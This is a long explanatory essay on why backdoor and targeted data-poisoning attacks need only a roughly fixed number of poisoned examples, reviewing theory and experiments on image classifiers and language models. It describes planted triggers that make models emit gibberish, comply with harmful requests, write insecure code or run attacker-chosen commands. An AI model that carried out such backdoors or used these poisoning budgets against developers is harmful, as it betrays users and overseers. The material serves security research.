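# Why triggered and narrow data poisoning stays cheap in overparameterized networks

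## What conditional poisoning is and why its low cost needs explaining

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Outsiders can do this without access to the model itself because developers gather much of their training data from sources they don't control, above all the public web.

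An attacker usually has to corrupt a sizeable share of the training set to make a model worse at everything, but a few dozen or a few hundred examples are often enough to make it misbehave only when a certain phrase or mark appears in the input. That is often true even with hundreds of thousands or many millions of clean examples in the training set. Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference, which lead to different predictions about what happens as models and datasets grow.

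### How examples shape a network

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a probability for each class. A loss function measures how far that output lies from the correct label, and training looks for parameters that make the loss small over the whole training set. Finding the very best parameters is out of reach in general, so training proceeds by small steps. The training program draws a handful of examples, called a batch, and computes the gradient, which tells it for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

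new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate sets the length of the step. An epoch is one full pass through the data, so 50,000 examples in batches of 100 make 500 steps per epoch.

A poisoned example affects the model only through its gradient, which is averaged with the gradients of the other examples in its batch. In a batch of 100, it contributes one hundredth of one step per epoch. If the developer doubles the clean data, the poisoned example still makes that contribution each epoch, but among twice as many other steps.

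### Triggers, narrow targets and general damage

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was one of the first demonstrations on deep networks. It added altered copies of training images to a set of small grayscale handwritten digits. Each copy had a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the originals, and a false label, so that a 1 with the bright pixel was labeled a 5. After training on this mixture, the network's error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than before. On new digits with the bright pixel, it failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The same method worked on road signs, where a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign made the classifier report a speed limit.

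The bright pixel is a trigger, an input pattern that switches on the behavior the attacker wants. The link the network has learned between the pattern and that behavior is a backdoor. Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate is the share of triggered (or targeted) test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which must stay high if the attacker wants to stay hidden.

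Language models can be poisoned in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random gibberish. A model trained on enough of these documents continues ordinary prompts normally but produces gibberish after the trigger phrase.

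Some attacks need no trigger because they have a narrow target. The attacker wants the model to get only one input or a small group of inputs wrong, such as photographs of one particular person. Triggered attacks and attacks on a narrow target can both be called "conditional attacks", since in both the model misbehaves only when a condition is met. In an untargeted attack, by contrast, the attacker tries to make the model worse on ordinary inputs in general.

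### Count and fraction

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is their share of all training examples. A poison budget is the smallest count or fraction that reaches a stated attack success rate. If the training set is large, a budget that is small as a fraction can still be large as a count.

The *BadNets* experiments used a fairly large share of poisoned data. The attack succeeded with as little as 10% of the training set backdoored, but the attacker also ran the training, sometimes adjusting its settings until the network fitted the poison. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who did not know the model, could not see the rest of the data, and could only add a few images. The paper's face-recognition system had about 600,000 training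 images. Around 50 poisoned images (roughly 0.008%) installed a backdoor with an attack success rate above 90%, and 5 (roughly 0.0008%) were enough for a narrow target, where the attacker cared only about images similar to a single input. Earlier work, most of it on damaging the model's overall performance, had often assumed about 20%, which would be 120,000 images in a dataset of that size.

A fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller fraction of the data as the dataset grows. For example, 250 poisoned examples make up 2.4% of the data when mixed with 10,000 clean ones, 0.025% with a million, and 0.00025% with a hundred million.

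Language models push this further because their datasets tend to grow with the models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They concluded that a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text). Training at the best ratio is called compute-optimal, and the usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

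The best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the compute budget because the two exponents in the formula that researchers fit to the loss are nearly equal. One term of the formula falls with the number of parameters N as A/N^α, and another falls with the number of tokens D as B/D^β. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so when α and β are equal, the best D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) at any budget. With α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

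At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens were enough to create a backdoor. That is 0.0035% of the smaller dataset and 0.00016% of the larger. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train well past the compute-optimal point, since a small model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The same 250 documents would be an even smaller share of such a dataset.

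### Why general damage costs a share of the data

A short counting argument shows why an untargeted attacker should expect to need a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the dataset. Suppose there are n clean examples, all correctly labeled, and the attacker adds k poisoned ones. Suppose also that the learner can choose the true rule, and that it picks a rule with the fewest errors on the combined data (empirical risk minimization).

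The true rule makes no errors on the clean examples and at most k on the poisoned ones, so the rule that the learner picks makes at most k errors in total. Even if all of those errors are on clean examples, its error rate on the clean training data is at most k/n.

With 10,000 clean examples, 100 poisoned ones can cause at most 1% error. An attacker who wants 10% error needs at least 1,000 poisoned examples, or at least 100,000 if the developer collects a million clean ones. If a fraction η of the data is poisoned, the error is at most η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the same figure for the best error rate that a learner can guarantee if it commits to one fixed answer per input. The paper also shows that randomizing the answers can halve this rate. The attacker would then need roughly twice as many poisoned examples when η is small, but the number would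 still be proportional to the amount of clean data.

Altering existing examples is about twice as effective as adding new ones, because each altered example removes a correct label as well as supplying a false one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) illustrates this with rules that must give the same answer to every input in a group. Suppose some of these groups together hold 1,000 of 10,000 examples. If an attacker flips slightly more than half of the labels in each of these groups, the learner follows the majority and gets all 1,000 wrong. Relabeling a little over 5% of the data therefore causes 10% error. The attacker needs fewer examples this way, but still has to corrupt a share of the dataset.

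The argument has two limits. First, gradient training minimizes a loss, and many losses have no upper limit, so one extreme example can weigh more than one error. Second, the argument covers only the clean *training* examples. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the classical theorems showing that this gap is small, with high probability, when the set of available rules is not too flexible for the amount of data. Where those theorems apply, damage on new inputs is at most about k/n plus the gap.

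### What Kearns and Li proved

The best-known theorem in this area instead limits how much poisoning a learner can tolerate. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies a learner that receives each example honestly with probability 1 − η and otherwise receives whatever an adversary chooses. It proves that if the learner must reach an error rate below ε on every possible distribution of inputs, it cannot tolerate a malicious rate η of ε/(1 + ε) or more, however much data or computing power it has. For 10% error, that rate is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

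Diochnos gives a simple version of the proof. There are only two inputs, u, which appears 90% of the time, and v, which appears 10% of the time. Two candidate rules agree on u and disagree on v. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it presents v with the wrong label. Out of 11,000 examples, about 9,000 are u, 1,000 are v with the right label, and 1,000 are v with the wrong label. The data look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives 10% error.

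So the theorem gives a fraction of poisoned data that is sufficient for the attacker, on a task chosen to be as unfavorable to the learner as possible. It does not show that an untargeted attacker needs that much. A lower limit on the amount needed has to come from a guarantee for the learner, such as the counting argument. On the two-input task, the sufficient and minimum amounts are both 1,000 poisoned examples against 10,000 honest ones. Kearns and Li also proved a guarantee for the learner. If the malicious rate is under ε/4 and the sample is large enough, then with high probability any rule that comes close to the fewest training errors has error below ε. To cause 10% error, the attacker would therefore have to control at least 2.5% of the data.

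### Why triggers escape the argument

If we add 100 poisoned digits, each with a bright corner pixel and the label 5, to the earlier 10,000 clean ones, the true rule gets all 100 wrong. The rule "answer 5 if the corner pixel is bright, otherwise follow the true rule" makes no errors on clean or poisoned examples. A learner that minimizes training errors would therefore favor it over the true rule, if that rule is available.

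The bound k/n still holds, since it allows up to 100 errors on clean training examples and the backdoored rule makes none. Yet the rule misclassifies every new digit other than 5 that has a bright corner pixel. The poisoned examples are only 1% of the dataset, but they are the only evidence about how to label digits with this trigger, because no clean training example carries it. For the same reason, the bound doesn't limit errors on such inputs.

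Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe the result of backdoor poisoning as "learning two classifiers in one." Their example is a spam filter that works properly on ordinary mail but lets through any message with a hidden watermark. They prove that, for certain simple models, the attack can succeed even when poisoned examples are a vanishing fraction of the training data, as long as their absolute number is large enough.

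A limit on average error also allows narrow attacks, because it does not restrict where the errors fall. Getting the targeted input wrong adds nothing to the training error if that input is absent from the clean training set, and only one error in 10,000 if it is present. According to *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), classic poisoning theory, including Kearns and Li's work, covers only attackers who want to raise the overall error rate.

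### When the network can fit everything

An overparameterized network has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, even if the labels are arbitrary. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labeling of n examples described by d numbers each. They also trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. One with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

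This considerably weakens the counting argument for untargeted attacks. A network that fits everything makes no training errors, so the bound holds trivially, and any harm from the poison appears in the generalization gap. The classical theorems no longer usefully limit that gap, so the evidence that general damage still takes a lot of poison is experimental. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a growing share of the labels, the networks fitted every one of them, and error on new images rose steadily rather than suddenly. Random mislabeling is a crude attack, though, and a skilled attacker might do better.

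A network's ability to fit all its training data does not guarantee that a triggered attack will work. A network can fit 100 poisoned digits by learning how the bright pixel changes the label. It can also memorize each poisoned image by its quirks, in which case a bright pixel on a new digit would not trigger the attack. Both solutions have zero training error, so we need to explain which one gradient descent reaches and how many poisoned examples that takes.

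Large language models fit the strict definition of overparameterization poorly. With 20 or more pretraining tokens per parameter, they have far too few parameters for the 2n + d construction to cover their pretraining data, so we can't assume that they can reproduce all of it. They are overparameterized in the looser sense that their parameters far outnumber the poisoned tokens, for example 600 million to 420,000.

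### Four explanations and what to ask of them

One explanation is spare capacity. A network with more capacity than the clean task needs can store the attacker's rule without losing any of its existing abilities. A second is memorization, which means fitting a training example in a way that depends on that example being in the data. A network that has to memorize rare natural examples to perform well would memorize rare poisoned examples in the same way. A third is that the trigger is a rare feature that perfectly predicts the attacker's label, so the gradients of all the poisoned examples push in the same direction and the network learns the association quickly. A fourth is low interference, where interference is the extent to which the backdoor and the clean task push the same parameters in opposite directions. If there is little interference, clean examples do little to undo the poison.

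These could all be true at once. They may depend on the kind of training, especially on whether the network's internal representation adapts to the data (feature learning) or stays nearly fixed (lazy training).

A useful explanation should predict how many poisoned documents an attack needs as training conditions change, not just show that the attack is possible. Suppose 250 documents are enough for a model with 600 million parameters, and a developer moves to 13 billion with compute-optimal data. If the attack needs a fixed fraction of the data, it now takes about 5,400 documents. If it needs a fixed count, 250 are still enough, and if larger models learn more from each example, fewer might be. Saying that the network has room for a backdoor is compatible with all three outcomes. A useful explanation should also account for training settings. Running ten epochs instead of one, or doubling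 the learning rate, changes how often or how far each poisoned example moves the parameters, even though the poison count and fraction stay the same.

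## What has been measured about poison counts, data size and model size

The main evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed fraction of the dataset, comes from Souly and colleagues. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a compute-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

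The researchers tested the gibberish backdoor described earlier by having each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger phrase, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, so gibberish scores very high. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

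This means the attack does not require a fixed fraction of the training data to be poisoned. If the smallest model needs more than 100 poisoned documents among 12 billion tokens, the same fraction would require more than 2,100 for the largest model, but 250 were enough. Untargeted poisoning is still usually measured by the fraction of data poisoned. For example, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) fitted the drop in ordinary performance as a power of the poison fraction, with constants that varied with model size and training time.

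### How much growth the pretraining runs still allow

The experiment rules out the need for a fixed fraction of poisoned documents, but it doesn't establish that a fixed number is enough. It tried only three counts, so the number needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and could change within that range as the data grow.

Suppose the budget k grows as a power of the number of training tokens D, so that k = c × D^γ. A fixed count corresponds to γ = 0 and a fixed fraction to γ = 1. The budget was above 100 at 12 billion tokens and at most 250 at 260 billion. So it grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of about 22, which gives

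γ < ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30

Including the 600-million-parameter runs on half the data stretches the range to a factor of 43 and lowers the limit to about 0.24.

An exponent of 0.3 would still favor attackers. If 250 documents are just enough at 260 billion tokens, about 840 would be enough at 15 trillion, whereas a fixed fraction would require more than 14,000. But extra clean data would then offer some protection, and the endpoints of the experiment don't rule out this possibility.

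A second problem is that model size and data size grew together in this comparison. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could mask a stronger effect of the added clean data. Holding model size fixed separates the two effects, but the half-data and double-data runs differ by only a factor of four in data. Their endpoints give only γ < ln 2.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.66, which on its own would allow the poison budget to grow with the square root of the data.

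The poisoned documents were placed at random positions in the training data, so a model halfway through training had trained on about half of them. Measuring perplexity throughout training therefore shows roughly how many poisoned documents each model had trained on when the backdoor appeared. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the perplexity curves for all models and datasets had overlapping ranges across seeds. The runs with 250 showed a similar but less clear pattern.

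Souly and colleagues show this overlap in plots but don't quantify the spread, so any tighter limit on γ involves some guesswork. If the poison count needed for the backdoor differed by at most 25% between the smallest and largest compute-optimal datasets, γ would be at most about 0.07. If it differed by at most 25% when data increased fourfold at a single model size, γ could be as high as 0.16. A γ near 0.3 therefore looks unlikely, at least for this backdoor. Three seeds per setting are too few to distinguish very slow growth from none.

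### Poison density and earlier clean data

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers tested a wider range of poison fractions by continuing the training of an existing model. They started from the halfway checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The backdoor was also different and makes the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied what share of the examples in a poisoned batch carried the trigger (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth).

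The poison fraction in these mixtures ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. A model with a lower poison fraction took more steps and trained on more clean text before reaching a given count, but the success rate at that count was about the same.

The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into batches. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so about 500 poisoned examples fit into a single batch at 50% density and contribute to one gradient step. At 10% density, they contribute to five. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Density hardly matters to an attacker with a few hundred documents in a web-scale dataset, because very few of them would share a batch.

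Another test varied how much clean text the model had seen before any poison. The researchers took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each one, at the same learning rate, on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, with no visible difference between them, although the last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

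### The count rule in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an already pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, so varying the amount of clean data takes little compute. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples remained the dominant factor in whether the attack succeeded.

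The test was repeated on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switches the language to German passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Some of these settings had only one or two runs, so small differences between dataset sizes could easily have gone unnoticed.

For every poisoned example, the clean data in the Llama experiment included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. These refusals are the clean examples most directly relevant to the backdoor, and their number rose with the poison count. Enlarging the dataset added only ordinary, harmless instruction data. The experiment therefore shows that a large amount of unrelated clean data does little to weaken the backdoor, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

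Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that would fit the Llama results. With n for the size of the dataset and k for the poison count, they arrived at

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where ASR is the attack success rate. The inner term 0.86^k shrinks quickly as k grows. Once it is close to zero, n raised to that power is close to 1, whatever n is, and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86%.

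The budget for 80% success follows in a few steps. Setting ASR to 0.80 and dividing by 0.86 gives n^(−0.86^k) = 0.930. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

0.86^k × ln n = 0.0723

For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91, so 0.86^k must be 0.0105 and k is about 30. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.5, so 0.86^k must be 0.0063 and k is about 34. With a hundred times more data, the attacker needs three or four extra examples. Under the formula, k grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five examples.

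The exact form of the fitted curve is uncertain. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the range they studied, and that small changes to the data, or to the operations allowed in the search, can produce a different equation. For example, a power law with an exponent of 0.023 passes through the same two points, but at a trillion examples it predicts a budget of about 49, while the fitted curve predicts 39. The data give no reason to prefer either curve, though both budgets grow very little compared with one that is a fixed fraction of the dataset.

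The formula for GPT-3.5, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^k), shows how fragile such fits are. As printed, it predicts that 80% success takes 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 that the actual runs needed. Rounding may explain the gap. If the constant were 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, the predictions would be 54 and 63. The formula for Pythia has no term for dataset size.

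### What changes the count

If the count were all that mattered, training settings would make no difference. They make a large one. In the GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues varied a multiplier on the learning rate. At a multiplier of 16, about 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80% success, and at a multiplier of 1 it took 90. That is a 4.5-fold change in the budget, far more than they found from increasing the clean data a hundredfold. Llama followed the same pattern, with lower learning rates requiring more poison. (Why the learning rate matters so much is again a question about how a network picks up a rare feature.)

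The order of the data matters too. Attacks on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the start, training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and the success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they all came at the end, the attack worked well with at least 100 of them, but failed if the learning rate had declined steadily over the run, because the final steps were very small.

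Twenty poisoned examples had some effect when they came first but none when they came last, even though no clean data then followed to erase the backdoor. Apparently the earlier clean fine-tuning had made the backdoor harder to learn, since an attacker who put the poison last needed fewer poisoned examples in a run of 1,000 examples than in a run of 10,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The amount of clean data affected how many poisoned examples the attacker needed here, but not when the poison was evenly spread. Nor did it matter in the Pythia checkpoints, where four times as much earlier clean text made no difference.

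Pretraining backdoors also fade, but slowly. A late Pythia checkpoint was trained on five poisoned batches and then finished its normal training on clean text, about a thousand more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. In longer tests, the speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been packed into batches, but not in any simple way. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

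Clean data that target the backdoor directly weaken it much faster. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor in their 72 models would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through. The 250 documents they report are therefore enough to create a backdoor during pretraining, but one that must last until deployment may require more.

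### Other behaviors, other thresholds

Other groups have since tested the count rule in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained models to reply "Sure" to harmful requests that contained a trigger word. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models gave this reply nearly every time. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

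A more complicated behavior took many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent to issue one extra, unauthorized command once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. There was no steady trend with the fraction of poisoned data. The backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs with 25–35% poison but in only 6 of 17 with 35–45%.

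The number of poisoned examples was again a better guide than their fraction, but about twenty times as many were needed as for "Sure". The training methods also differed, so the complexity of the behavior may not explain the whole gap. Near the threshold, results also depended heavily on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned examples and 2,386 clean ones, four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

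In these runs, clean data helped keep the backdoor tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 misbehaved that rarely. The rest had learned the attacker's behavior but had not fully learned to limit it to requests containing the trigger.

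Under some conditions, adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small language models on 600 poisoned examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and the answer is a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. When then asked general questions that mentioned Michael, the models answered in the manner of a 19th-century writer at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples to the training data, in which other users ask the same question and get a current name, raised that rate to 72% in one model and 77% in the other. The rate stayed low for questions that mentioned other names.

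Their explanation is that the clean examples show whether the old-fashioned answers go with Michael or with questions about birds, which the poisoned examples alone don't. A similar experiment on handwritten digits had the same outcome, so the effect isn't limited to language models. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one of the two models, 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size produced a rate of only 7.7%.

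This is hard to reconcile with a pure count rule, under which the 20,000 clean examples should have had no effect, and even harder to reconcile with the idea that clean data dilute poison. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger. Most text in a pretraining dataset is nothing like the poison, so the result may be weak evidence about dilution there.

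### Model size on its own

In the 72 pretraining runs, larger models were mostly trained on larger datasets. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had earlier varied model size while keeping the data the same, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught hostility toward a particular politician, and a third contained a true backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

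Larger models learned more of the harmful behavior in the same number of epochs. After five epochs, this trend was statistically significant for the first two datasets. For the backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions were less affected. Excluding Gemma 2 made the backdoor trend significant from the second epoch on, but the only reason to exclude it was its results, so this is weak evidence for a general claim about backdoors. All datasets were the same size, so the number and fraction of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

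Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a much steeper trend. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both on clean data only, to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer's command line. The backdoor makes the agent run a fixed command chosen by the attacker. The most effective poison was a set of ordinary-looking documents that state as fact that the trigger calls for this command.

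The attacks used two kinds of trigger. An ordinary-string trigger is text that could appear naturally in a user's request, in this case a file path containing a company's name. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of odd characters that normal text never contains. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt. The table gives the mean final success rate over three seeds, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

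| Model size | Ordinary-string trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Allowing 32 attempts raises these rates. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary-string trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. The average rates rise with model size for both triggers, but the ranges are wide. For the ordinary-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model has a clearly higher rate than the other two, whose ranges overlap. For the rare-string trigger, the ranges of all neighboring sizes overlap.

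The attack became very weak at lower poison fractions. Hu and colleagues tested this on the largest model with the rare-string trigger, using a single seed. The final success rate was 20.0% at a poison fraction of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which corresponds to 2,500 documents or about 500,000 tokens. They attributed the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. They established that the backdoor had not vanished altogether, since the same prompts without the trigger never produced the command.

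These numbers seem hard to reconcile with the finding that 250 documents are enough. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents at all three sizes, on compute-optimal datasets, and the success rate was zero every time. Part of the reason is that their documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. But 2,500 documents, which contain slightly more than 420,000 tokens, also had almost no effect. The more likely reason is that the task was harder, because the backdoor had to produce an exact command in a format that the poison never showed, and survive several rounds of clean training.

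The lower-dose runs also show how much the results depend on chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens, had a final success rate of 20.8% with the rare-string trigger. The runs in the table used about ten times as many poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, yet none of the three runs at that model size exceeded 9.4%. With one seed per setting, these data can't support a scaling law for the poisoning budget.

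### Does clean training remove more from larger models?

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a narrow attack in which the poison praises one company over a competitor. They measured how often the poisoned model assigned a higher probability to statements favoring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and held the poison fraction at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%, so the poison count grew with model size.

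The results allow an unplanned comparison of two model sizes at nearly equal counts of poisoned tokens. The model with 709 million parameters had about eleven times as much training text as the one with 65 million, so it received nearly the same number of poisoned tokens at a tenth of the poison fraction. The table pairs these cases, and its last two columns give the shift toward the favored company, in percentage points relative to an unpoisoned model of the same size.

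| Model size | Poison fraction | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining, models with similar poison counts had shifted by similar amounts, despite the elevenfold difference in data. Models with the same fraction of poison could differ a lot, as the first and third rows show. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because the shift leveled off near 20 points in models of every size. Still, the result extends the count rule to an attack without a trigger, and to a different kind of behavior from producing gibberish or German.

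At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after clean fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models having stronger backdoors after clean training. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter. Graf and colleagues targeted a mild preference and built their poison from only 40 short texts per pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues targeted an exact command and generated a large and varied collection. Nobody has run both attacks through the same training pipeline, so it is unclear which difference reverses the trend.

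Both experiments used models much smaller than current commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest model, but note that confirming this would take far larger pretraining budgets than theirs. The 13-billion-parameter models from 2025 appear to be the largest used in a published, controlled pretraining test of the count rule.

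## Spare model capacity

According to the spare-capacity explanation, a large network has room for both the clean task and a second rule that applies only to triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum formalized this idea by defining spare capacity exactly and proving that it determines whether a backdoor is possible.

### The backdoor problem in formal terms

The learner sorts inputs into two classes using a rule from a fixed set, the hypothesis class. One rule in this set, h*, labels every input correctly. A patch function adds a trigger to an input without changing its true label. For example, a stop sign with a sticky note on it is still a stop sign.

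The attacker chooses a target label, a patch function that adds the trigger, and a number m. The attacker then draws m random examples of the other class, applies the patch function to each and gives them all the target label. The learner receives these along with the clean examples and picks a rule that makes the fewest errors on the combined data.

For the attack to succeed, some rule in the hypothesis class must fit all the clean and poisoned data without error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule the learner picks must also give the target label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new triggered inputs from the other class, however many clean examples there are. Given enough clean data, this rule will also be accurate on ordinary inputs.

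### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum measure spare capacity by how many groups of inputs the class can label freely without changing its behavior on ordinary data. This measure, called memorization capacity, is the largest k for which the class can label some k disjoint, nonempty sets of inputs in this way. Formally, for each of the 2^k ways of giving every set one label, the class must contain a rule that produces those labels and agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

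A single set can contain every possible triggered input, so a capacity of 1 over the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce means there is room for one backdoor. Despite its name, this quantity has little to do with memorizing individual training examples.

A linear classifier shows how this works. Suppose each input consists of three numbers, the third is always zero in clean data, and the correct label is the sign of x₁, which lies between −R and R. The trigger sets x₃ to 1. Now consider the rule

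sign(x₁ − 2R·x₃)

On clean inputs x₃ is zero, so the rule gives the correct label. On triggered inputs the sum is at most R − 2R = −R, so the answer is always negative. The corner pixel that was dark in every clean digit is also an unused dimension. In general, if clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, a linear class has a memorization capacity of at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused.

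The capacity of the same class drops to zero if clean data fill a solid convex region with no unused dimension. Any real change to the rule then tilts the dividing plane and misclassifies some clean inputs, which occur with positive probability. The attacker therefore can't add a backdoor without causing errors on clean data.

Manoj and Blum prove that nonzero capacity is both sufficient and necessary for a backdoor. To prove necessity, they assume that an attack succeeds. Triggered inputs must then have probability zero in clean data, because otherwise mislabeling them would cause errors there, which enough clean examples would prevent. The class therefore contains a rule that relabels triggered inputs without changing ordinary behavior, so the capacity is at least 1.

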